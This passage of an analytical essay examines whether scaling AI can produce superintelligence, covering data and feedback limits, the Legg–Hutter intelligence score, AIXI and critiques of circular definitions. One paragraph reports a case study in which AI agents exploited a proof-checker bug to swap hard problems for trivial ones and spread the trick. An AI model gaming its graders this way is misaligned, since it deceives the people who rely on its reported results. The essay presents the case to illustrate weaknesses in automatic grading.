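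The obvious substitute is text written by models. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output leads to a plateau or even to worse models. Filtering helps a great deal where a computer can check the answers. For example, a model can write and attempt many mathematics problems, and the developer can keep only the solutions that pass. Using more inference compute on each answer can also produce better examples than the model normally would, and training on those improves the next model.

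Developers also build simulated environments in which a model earns rewards for what it achieves. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess in four hours of training. The article reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and, by some guesses, use about 20% of their compute to generate data.

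Davidson expects these substitutes to be enough. He argues that a system that had learned law, video games and drug discovery from digital environments would probably have acquired a general way of learning, and might then need only a little human data for physical work. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, replies that much of the necessary information does not exist in any form. Skilled workers often cannot put what they know into words, and some of the relevant studies have not begun. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings, and their first attempt to use them would fail.

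Peter McIntyre's company builds training environments for several leading AI developers, and his experience supports part of Reed's case. Building environments that teach models to resist malicious instructions requires experts in attacking models, and few are available to hire. He warns that trying to go too fast will "just produce slop". The shortage also weakens the claim that scaling alone is enough, because more computing power does not supply the experts who design each environment.

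Genewein and colleagues conclude that limits on data could slow progress without blocking it. That seems reasonable for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but less so for management or laboratory work, where simulations are poor and a result may take years.

### Feedback beyond human ability

Plentiful data would not help if nobody could tell good answers from bad ones. Human judges can train a model on questions they understand, but their ratings become unreliable when the model's work exceeds their ability. Chess avoids this problem because the rules determine who won, so a program can improve past every human by playing against itself. No comparable rule determines which of two long-term economic plans is better.

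Automatic graders also have weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents posted warnings, tried to alert the organisers and eventually organised a boycott, but they couldn't stop the cheating. Mathematical proofs are among the easiest work to check by machine, so graders for vaguer tasks will probably be easier to exploit.

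Developers could have AI systems set tests for one another or compete directly. They could also reward open-ended achievements such as scientific progress, but this feedback would arrive rarely and slowly. According to Genewein and colleagues, no one has yet worked out how to build a practical test of general intelligence above the human level. Recursive self-improvement depends on such a test, because an automated researcher must be able to tell whether a new system is better than the last.

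The problem is less severe wherever checking an answer is much easier than finding one. People can confirm that a drug cures a disease even if they could never have designed the drug. Training beyond human ability could therefore work well in some fields and badly in others, and the resulting system would not meet any definition of superintelligence that requires superiority in nearly all fields.

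### Brute force and the price of time

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give a mathematical argument that questions what rising scores show, even when the feedback is perfect. They consider tasks for which a program can check any proposed answer. A machine with unlimited time could try every possible answer until one passed, without having learned anything about the subject.

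They build on an older result by Leonid Levin and Solomonoff about a universal solver, a single procedure that can handle any such task. Its running time satisfies

T_U ≤ 2^ℓ × T_A

where T_U is the time the universal solver takes, T_A is the time taken by the best program made specially for the task, and ℓ is the length of that program in bits. For a program of only 100 bits, 2^ℓ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even if T_A were a single operation, the bound would be more than 10,000 times the 10²⁶ operations of a very large training run.

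Learning can shorten this search. Achille and Soatto show that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data share with the solution. Each shared bit can halve the search time, so 40 bits could make the search about a trillion times faster. A system with no penalty for time can perform perfectly by brute force without learning anything, but one that minimises time must have learned at least as many bits as its speed-up requires.

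They conclude that charts of accuracy against model size can mislead, because a model with more resources may score higher by searching more while gaining less insight. In the limit, it becomes what they call a savant. They would instead measure success per unit of time or compute.

The theorem does not show that scaling today's models fails. Nobody has unlimited compute, and 2^ℓ is so large that a system that solves hard problems with a feasible amount of compute must have learned a great deal. In practice, a higher score obtained with a thousand times more inference compute is weaker evidence of learning than the same score obtained with the original amount. The result also applies only to tasks with a reliable checker, which Achille and Soatto acknowledge is a narrow setting.

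### What researchers expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) also surveyed 475 people about whether scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" (TechSpot, *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*). About 67% of the participants came from academia and 53% from North America (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*). Only 19% came from companies (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

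The result shows that doubt about scaling was common among academics, but it is hard to interpret more precisely. The question covered current approaches in general, not just the language models in The Decoder's headline, and respondents may have disagreed about how much a method can change and still count as current. The panel began work in summer 2024, when reasoning systems had barely appeared. The question was also about AGI, and people who doubt that scaling will reach human level presumably doubt even more that it will reach superintelligence.

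Altman, who is sometimes counted among the new doubters, seems to have predicted a further advance without saying that AGI depends on one. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (March 2026) quotes him betting that "there is another new architecture to find". Altman compared the likely gain to that of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, over the earlier LSTM networks. The remark appears to come from a talk to student programmers at Stanford on 14 February. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he told second-year students there that they would graduate into a world with AGI. At a later Stanford talk, The Decoder reports, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided".

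Genewein and colleagues take a position between Altman's and Marcus's. They agree with the critics that scaling up pre-training alone will not produce AGI or superintelligence, and they report that today's models plateau fairly quickly when given more inference compute. But they think the current method may develop smoothly into one that is enough, more by gaining components than by being replaced.

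Someone can believe that scaling alone is not enough and still expect superintelligence fairly soon, because the missing method may not take long to find. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably last. Under this rule, if the latest major advance is t years old, the chance that no comparable advance arrives in the next x years is t/(t + x). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. The rule is crude, and the next advance might not supply what LeCun or Sutskever thinks is missing.

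Most of the critics' arguments are compatible with scaling in the broad sense. LeCun, Marcus and Sutskever each hope to find a better method, which developers could then scale with the same large computers. A new method would not so easily remove the need to wait for physical experiments or to evaluate work that no human can judge. Those constraints apply to scaling in either sense, but they are more a reason to expect slow or uneven progress than to think superintelligence impossible.

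## The case for defining intelligence as the ability to reach goals

Supporters and critics of scaling often disagree about what happens inside a model, such as whether it grasps cause and effect or can form a new concept. Many AI researchers prefer to define intelligence as the ability to reach goals in many environments. Under this achievement definition, questions about a model's inner workings matter only if the answers change what the system can do.

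Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, gave the best-known version of this definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, looked for what they had in common, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it. They then turned the definition into a formula that scores every possible agent.

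### Why researchers judge intelligence by results

Tests designed for people work badly on machines. An IQ score compares a person with other people, so on a similar scale for machines, a machine's score would fall whenever other machines improved. Some IQ tests include memory and arithmetic, which are trivial for a computer. Animals raise the same difficulty. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so a visual test would underrate them.

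Researchers could instead define intelligence as a list of abilities. Legg and Hutter cite a statement signed by 52 experts that names reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning, among others. They agree that these abilities help an agent reach its goals, but they regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities rather than a fixed set of them. A machine might succeed through abilities that people lack, and a list based on people would leave those out.

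An achievement definition also needs no theory of consciousness. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. Both cases suggest that a system could perform well without real intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding improves performance somewhere, their score already reflects it. If it makes no measurable difference, it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. This is a good answer for an engineer, but it won't satisfy someone who uses "intelligent" to mean "understands what it is doing".

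People's hopes and fears about superintelligence are mostly about what it could do, such as find a cure for a patient's disease or break into a bank's systems. Whether a machine can do these things doesn't depend on whether it is conscious.

The definition mixes ability with effort, since a system that could solve a problem but never tried would earn no credit. Legg and Hutter accept this because an intelligence that never pursued a goal would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

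### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter treat every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

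The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score. π is the agent, represented by its policy, the rule by which it chooses each action given everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, including its rule for giving rewards. V(μ,π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and it can never exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. Σ sums the weighted rewards over all the environments of this kind that a program can describe.

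There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones, as Solomonoff's ideal predictor does, because they think an intelligent agent expects simple patterns. A complex environment can still be easy. If it gives full reward whatever the agent does, even an agent that acts at random will do perfectly.

Breadth matters far more to this score than skill at one task. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, would earn a high reward at chess and very little elsewhere. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add less than 10^−301 to Deep Blue's score. Legg and Hutter conclude that a very basic learner, which only records the rewards that followed each action, would outscore Deep Blue because it could exploit simple patterns in many environments. They could not say where people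 would rank, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

By the same arithmetic, any other complicated task, such as running a hospital, would also add almost nothing to the score. A high score is therefore a poor guide to how useful a system would be in the real world. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, acknowledge this criticism. They suggest that researchers could limit the average to tasks of present and future human interest, although that would require further assumptions about which tasks those are.

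### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Policy A does badly in the simplest environment and well in the other two, while policy B does the opposite.

| | Simplest environment | Middle environment | Most complex environment | Score | Score with weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
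| Weight | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | | |
| Reward for A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4375 | 0.70 |
| Reward for B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |

A scores (1/2 × 0.2) + (1/4 × 0.9) + (1/8 × 0.9), or 0.4375. B scores 0.525 and ranks higher, although it does well in only one of the three environments. If the weights are reversed, A scores 0.70 and B only 0.2625, even though neither policy has changed.

A researcher could reverse the weights without making a mistake, because a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. Choosing this machine is like choosing a programming language, and an environment that needs a long description in one language may need only a short one in another.

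The choice of universal machine can change Legg–Hutter rankings, though it hardly matters for many other purposes. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines changes every complexity by at most a constant number of bits. A predictor that uses a different machine therefore makes at most a fixed number of extra mistakes. But the Legg–Hutter score uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. In the toy case, a difference of two bits was enough to reverse the ranking.

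Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. Without that restriction, the effect can be large, as Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They describe an environment in which one first action brings full reward forever and another brings none. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so an agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on its first action. They also prove that any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine.

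Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, so a defender of the score could insist on a natural one, but nobody has found a neutral way to choose it. One proposal was to favour machines that others can imitate with a short translation program, but they report that the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring a short translation to one trusted machine doesn't help either, because someone still has to choose the trusted machine.

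*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) keeps the idea of intelligence as performance but rejects these weights. It supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but not the appeal to simplicity. Combining the results into a single score still requires something to replace the weights.

Comparing agents task by task avoids the weights. In the toy case, a policy that earned 0.95 in all three environments would beat both A and B under any weighting. This method can work on a limited list of tasks, but it fails across all computable environments, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes a rival for doing anything else. Definitions like Bostrom's, which require superiority in practically every field, depend less on the weights, because a system that outdid people at nearly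 everything would score higher overall unless most of the weight fell on the exceptions. The weights matter much more for today's models, which are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

### AIXI and the upper limit

AIXI, which Hutter described in 2000, has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score if both use the same reference machine. It adds planning to Solomonoff's predictor, which starts by favouring simpler environments and updates after each observation. At every step, AIXI calculates the expected future reward of every possible course of action and takes the best next action.

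No computer can do this exactly. Finding an environment's complexity means finding the shortest program that describes it. A computer could try short programs one by one, but some of them run forever, and no general method can tell which unfinished programs will eventually stop. Even if all the complexities were known, planning would take too much computation. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^40 possible sequences over 20 steps, a hundred trillion times the 10^26 operations in a very large training run.

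For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact Legg–Hutter score. Legg and Hutter compare this to randomness, which mathematicians can define precisely even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. They suggested estimating the score from a large sample of simulated environments. Legg and Veness took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and warned that building a practical test from the definition was not straightforward.

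AIXI has the best average, but it doesn't win every time. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. "Yes" earns the note and "no" loses it, so by the thirteenth note any intelligent player says "yes". If the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth, a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive by luck. An ideal agent makes the best choice given what it knows, but that choice may still turn out badly.

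A top score also limits what "more intelligent" can mean. Every score lies between 0 and 1, so a machine can be a hundred times as intelligent as a person on this scale only if the person scores below 0.01. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2. With those weights, no agent could score twice as high as a random one. The scale can rank agents once the reference machine is fixed, but ratios between scores mean little.

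Computable agents can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, at least when distant rewards count for less than near ones. Leike and Hutter prove this with a table that stores AIXI's moves up to the point where the remaining rewards hardly matter. The table resembles Block's conversation machine, and the proof doesn't help engineers, because they would already need to know what AIXI would do to fill in the table.

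AIXI's behaviour also depends on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter construct one that makes AIXI nearly certain that departing from a particular habit will permanently end its reward. AIXI never tests this belief as long as the habit keeps yielding reasonably high reward. It can therefore keep using a method of predicting ones and zeros that is right only a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, from acting at all.

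Extra exploration can correct such errors. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names one method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, favouring the more probable ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter note that one well-studied exploring agent must sometimes take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

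AIXI therefore shows that a maximum of intelligence is a coherent idea once someone has fixed the tasks and their weights. It gives no estimate of how far people fall below that maximum, or how close a larger language model would come to it. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a method of learning, so it is fair to compare it with the way developers train a model, not with the finished model. On any particular set of tests, a more specialised system might beat AIXI.

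### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a less mathematical version of the achievement definition in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He begins with optimization power, the ability to steer the future toward outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering. Deep Blue steered the chessboard toward positions it counted as wins, while Kasparov tried to steer the board elsewhere. Someone who could not predict any of Deep Blue's moves could still predict that it would win. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city may not know which turns a friend will take to the airport, but can still predict that the friend will get there.

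*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* describes this power as hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. Car parts put together at random would almost never make something that could travel, so a working car is a very small target. An outcome takes more optimization to reach when a smaller share of the possible outcomes are at least as good. Reaching the best millionth of the possibilities means halving them about 20 times, and the best billionth about 30 times.

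Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" separates human engineering from natural selection, which also produces remarkable designs but takes far longer.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, also use the idea of optimization power. They argue that human-level AI would have a good chance of leading to vastly superhuman AI. This argument depends on a concept of intelligence that extends beyond the human level.

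The word "efficient" makes a large difference to the debate about scaling. Suppose a developer gives a model a thousand times more inference compute and it solves more problems. If it earns more reward over the full range of environments, its Legg–Hutter score rises, however much computing it uses. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the model might be no more intelligent, only using more resources. Legg and Hutter considered adding limits on resources and called the idea "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that real machines face such limits anyway, and that a discovery that removed them would make agents more intelligent. Two people can therefore agree that intelligence means reaching goals and still disagree about whether scaling increases it.

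Yudkowsky puts limited weight on his definition. He compares asking "What is intelligence?" to early scientists asking why fire is hot. Defining fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in, would have built a mistaken theory into the question. It was safer to point at the bright, hot stuff coming from burning sticks and investigate that. He also admits that the size of a target in a space of possibilities is hard to connect to most of the historical evidence.

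Yudkowsky's example of a bad definition comes from another writer, who defined self-improvement as an increase in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated program. This quantity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky replies that "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality" and that a machine could rewrite its code and then invent powerful technologies without meeting this definition, so the proof sets no limit on such a machine.

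### DeepMind's definition and the moving human baseline

Genewein and colleagues draw inspiration from the Legg–Hutter score but don't use it to measure actual systems. Their standard for superintelligence is the best that tens of thousands of coordinated experts could achieve in ten years with the technology of 2010, whether through teamwork or one brilliant member.

The standard has to limit which tools the humans can use, because people who could build anything might match any machine by first building a superintelligence. Even if nobody built one, every improvement in AI tools would raise the standard that the next machine had to beat, since a laboratory with modern AI can do more than one without it.

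Fixing the technology at 2010 means the humans start without modern AI. The limits on time and the number of people are meant to stop them from building a superintelligence during the test. Genewein and colleagues state that such a group could not build one, and history gives this claim some support. Between 2010 and 2020, AI researchers got as far as GPT-3, even though computer chips improved throughout the decade. But those researchers were not a coordinated team with a single aim, so their progress is only a rough guide.

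Genewein and colleagues considered another definition that does not depend on a date. A system would count as superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of people. They rejected this "human obsolescence" definition partly because it could set a much higher bar, since people with good AI tools might keep contributing long after the machine had surpassed them. They also pointed out that people would still have to decide which results were useful or worthwhile, however intelligent the machine became.

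The 2010 baseline gives machines an advantage that will grow with time. A system built in 2030 could learn from twenty years of research that the imagined experts had never seen. For example, scientists first showed in 2012 how to use CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place, so a machine trained on later papers would start far ahead on many problems in genetics. Part of its lead would come from human discoveries, but all of it would count as the machine's intelligence under the definition. An evaluator could reduce this error by choosing problems on which little has changed since 2010, but would struggle to find enough of them to cover virtually all human activity.

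## The charge that such definitions make the claim empty

If intelligence means the ability to reach goals, a superintelligence is by definition very good at reaching them. Critics object that people treat this consequence of the definition as a discovery about machines. Some critics doubt that "intelligence" names a single thing that anyone could increase. Others complain that the word explains nothing, or that its meaning changes partway through an argument. These objections differ in how much they weaken the claim about scaling.

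### A theory of betterness

Robin Hanson compared intelligence to betterness in "The Betterness Explosion", a 2011 blog post collected in *Our Future*. He imagines that someone discovers the basics of a general theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and to improve the theory itself. After several rounds, this person runs better businesses, wins elections and could conquer the world, so it seems very important that the discoverer be nice.

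Hanson expects this to sound silly, because "better" mostly describes what people want, and there is little reason to think one theory covers all of it. But he points out that some people seriously tell the same story about intelligence, in which a machine with a powerful theory of intelligence makes itself more intelligent, gets better at improving itself, and within days or weeks can do almost anything. Hanson thinks "intelligence" here means little more than mental betterness. An intelligent person, company or nation has many useful capabilities, and improving many capabilities at once is usually hard. He allows an exception for removing an artificial restriction, as when a heavily drugged person gets better at almost everything once the drug wears off.

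An earlier post in the same collection, "Is The City-ularity Near?" (2010), gives a reason for Hanson's doubt. He cites an estimate that land in the New York area was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how the city is organised. Someone with a deep theory of cities could in principle create that value on empty land and use the profits to dominate everyone else. Nobody worries about this, because a city works well when people get thousands of details right, and he expects the same of minds.

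This argument is empirical and could be wrong. Hanson accepts that a grand theory of intelligence is possible, but wants clearer signs that one exists before he takes the fear seriously. He was also writing about a single machine that overtakes everyone else, so applying his argument to scaling extends it. More compute might improve many abilities together, as happens when a drug wears off, or each ability might need separate work, as each district of a city needs its own repairs. Researchers can find out which is closer only by measuring how different abilities change as models grow.

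### Deleting the word

*The Futility of Intelligence*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer XiXiDu, attacks the use of "intelligence" as an explanation. XiXiDu suggests deleting the word from a sentence to see whether anything is lost. One example is the prediction that an AI will take over the world "by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology". Without the reference to intelligence, the prediction is that the AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology. Both versions predict the same events, and neither explains how the AI would do it.

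A companion test replaces "intelligence" with "magic". According to XiXiDu, saying that "superhuman magic" gains control of physical tools through the internet is as informative as saying that "superhuman intelligence" does. XiXiDu doesn't object to explanations that name a specific procedure. If someone says that a machine sorts a list with the quicksort algorithm, a reader can look up quicksort and check the explanation.

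One commenter replied that "The cheetah will win the race because it is fast" does explain something, since the cheetah might instead have had a head start or rivals who weren't trying. Similarly, General Lee might have won his battles because he was intelligent, or because he had more soldiers, better weapons or good luck. Calling him intelligent rules out these other explanations without describing what happened in his brain. In the nanotechnology example, calling the AI intelligent suggests that it will work out the design itself instead of stealing it. The deletion test therefore shows that the word "intelligent" explains little in such sentences, but not that it is meaningless.

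Another commenter asked how anyone could tell an intelligent general from a lucky one. By chance alone, a general would win four out of four evenly matched battles one time in sixteen. Suppose brilliant generals always win. If half of all generals are brilliant, a general with four wins in four battles has about a 94% chance of being brilliant. If only one in a hundred is brilliant, the chance is about 14%. A participant suggested also checking whether the general was good at chess and war games, and what other generals thought of his tactics. This kind of evidence makes "he won because he was intelligent" more than a restatement of the fact that he won.

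### Patel's dilemma

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) raises the objection that bears most directly on superintelligence. In a conversation, Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

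He could have chosen a narrower definition, such as skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. But physicists are very good at this and don't run the world. Patel attributes power mainly to the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate. The claim that intelligence brings power is therefore true by definition if intelligence is defined broadly, but unproved if it is defined narrowly.

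The Stalin example is less convincing than the dilemma itself. Achievement definitions such as the Legg–Hutter score average an agent's results over many environments, while Stalin's record comes from a single life in which he came to command a state. A fairer test would put Stalin and a physicist through the same series of situations, such as starting a new job, fighting a lawsuit and rescuing a failing farm, with the same money and allies each time. Stalin might do well or badly, so the ability to reach goals is different from power, provided the comparison holds resources equal.

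But if a defender holds resources equal, the definition no longer implies that a highly intelligent agent would be powerful. A high score then shows what an agent does with given resources, not whether it would acquire more. One reader replied to Patel that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's social intuition and run as thousands of cooperating copies. That may be true, but it is a prediction about which abilities developers will manage to combine, and no definition of intelligence supports it.

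The dilemma exposes an easy mistake in arguments about scaling, which is to change the meaning of "intelligence" partway through. Someone might argue that scaling raises intelligence, as tests of mathematics and programming show, that intelligence is the ability to reach goals, and that scaling therefore raises the ability to reach goals of every kind. Both premises are defensible, but the first uses "intelligence" to mean test performance and the second uses it to mean general effectiveness, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Patel doesn't lay out this argument, but he makes a related point. Developers currently make AI smarter by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at those tasks is not strongly correlated with power.

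### Generality measured by human beings

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that definitions of "general" can be circular too. People often call human intelligence general because an educated adult can do many kinds of things, or because people can specialise in anything from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues object that both arguments define generality by what humans can do and then present humans as the best example of it.

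Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is superb compared with other people, but computer programs play far better than he does. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and don't notice because they compare themselves with one another.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. These positions are compatible, since Hassabis and Musk are describing an idealised brain.

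If "general" means "able to do what humans do", then "humans are general" is circular and almost empty, but this does little to weaken claims about scaling. The claim that a larger model will match people at everything they do could still be false, because the definition doesn't guarantee that any machine will meet it. A single task at which the model did worse than people would be enough to refute it.

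Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. This is a fair objection to making a near-perfect score the goal of AI research, but not to using the definition to compare agents, since one agent can score higher than another without coming close to the maximum.

Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, has a gap of the kind they criticise. Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform tasks beyond human ability that have "utility". They acknowledge that they haven't defined utility. Until someone does, a defender can dismiss any failure outside the human range by calling the task useless. The part about human tasks is easier to test, because they propose to measure how quickly a system learns new ones.

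### Why the central claim is not a tautology

Replacing a word with its definition can reveal a tautology. "A superintelligence can outdo people at almost any cognitive task" becomes "a system that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks can outdo people at almost any cognitive task", which no observation could refute. But "scaling alone will produce a superintelligence" becomes "adding compute, model size and data to the present method will produce a system that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks". The second half of this sentence doesn't repeat the first, and the prediction could easily fail.

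A broad definition makes the prediction bolder. Suppose superintelligence requires ten abilities and scaling has a 90% chance of producing each. If these chances are independent, the chance of getting all ten is only about 35%. If all ten depend on a single underlying ability, the chance could be as high as 90%. So people who define superintelligence as a general power to reach goals need more evidence that scaling will produce it than people who define it as skill at mathematics.

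The definition becomes a problem when someone uses it as evidence that the prediction is true, or to explain how a machine would succeed. Hanson, XiXiDu, Patel, and Goldfeder and colleagues each describe part of this problem. None of them divides it into the four forms below, which also cover disputes about compute that they don't discuss.

### Four forms of circularity

The most familiar form is a list of things that a superintelligence could do. "A superintelligence could design better chips than any human team" is true by definition if the definition covers chip design. No observation could refute it, since a machine that couldn't design better chips would not be a superintelligence. This is harmless unless someone takes it as a reason to expect such a machine. It was harmless in Good's argument about machines that design machines.

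"A superintelligence could cure every cancer" doesn't follow from the definition, though it resembles claims that do. A machine could be far better than people at cancer research even if some cancers have no cure. Someone who defends the sentence by pointing to the definition is also assuming that every cancer is curable. Evidence could count against this assumption. For example, machines that clearly surpassed human researchers might keep failing to cure one type of tumour and eventually discover why no treatment could work.

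The circularity is less obvious in "capability rises with effective compute". Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by the compute a method needs to reach a fixed performance. Effective compute therefore depends partly on performance, which it is supposed to predict. In the invented example below, a developer has measured an old method at two levels of compute and then tries two new methods.

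| Method | Physical compute (operations) | Test score | Measured efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10²⁴ | 60 | 1 | 10²⁴ |
| Old | 10²⁵ | 70 | 1 | 10²⁵ |
| New, better | 10²⁴ | 70 | 10 | 10²⁵ |
| New, worse | 10²⁵ | 60 | 0.1 | 10²⁴ |

The worse method needs ten times as much compute as the old one to score 60. Its measured efficiency is therefore only a tenth, and its effective compute is still 10²⁴, so the result fits the rule even though the extra compute seems to have brought no improvement. For any score on the old method's curve, the developer can calculate an efficiency that makes the new result fit.

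Part of the claim is still empirical. If the old method's score had stayed at 60 when the developer raised its physical compute, the claim would have been false for that method. Researchers can also use efficiency to make a real prediction if they measure it before the run they want to predict. If the better method remains ten times as efficient at larger scales, it should score as high with 10²⁵ operations as the old method would with 10²⁶. A much lower score would show that the advantage had shrunk. The method could also turn out to be ten times as efficient on one test and no more efficient on another. A forecast that extends effective compute over many years assumes that neither problem will be serious.

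A third form of circularity arises when people decide what counts as scaling only after seeing what works. The claim "Every major advance in language models came from scaling" cannot be refuted if the speaker calls whatever worked scaling. The training stages that developers have added since GPT-3 all use compute, so the speaker can call all of them scaling. If a larger model disappoints, the speaker can reply that the developer scaled the wrong thing.

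The remedy is to list the permitted methods beforehand, so that progress that depends on any other method counts against the claim. Without such a list, we learn little from agreement about scaling. Goldfeder and colleagues, for example, accept Sutton's argument that methods that exploit growing computation tend to win, yet they reject the idea of a single architecture for everything and favour world models. Critics can cheat in the opposite direction by calling every small adjustment a new method, so that scaling alone never gets credit.

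Sceptics can also build their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The claim that "scaling produces skill but never intelligence" may be true only because of how the speaker defines "intelligence". The definition most open to this misuse comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise it by building knowledge of the task into a system or by giving the system unlimited training data. With enough of either, a system can perform very well without being able to handle anything new.

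Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. The measure applies to a stated range of tasks and accounts for how much generalisation they demand. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks not known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

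This definition is reasonable because skill doesn't always show a general ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used such an ability to learn it, but a chess program may not have one. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that critics respond to every success in AI by saying "that's not thinking", a habit known as the AI effect. Chollet thinks this complaint confuses the program with the researchers whose intelligence produced it. He concludes that skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task itself is to acquire a broad range of new skills.

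The definition becomes circular if a sceptic attributes every gain from scaling to extra training data and never to greater intelligence. Suppose a model trained on 1 million examples solves 40 of 100 unfamiliar problems, and another trained on 100 million solves 80. If efficiency is crudely measured as problems solved per million examples, it falls from 40 to 0.8. To keep the ratio steady, the second model would have had to solve 4,000 of the 100 problems. No result could have counted in favour of adding data, so the experiment could not test the sceptic's claim.

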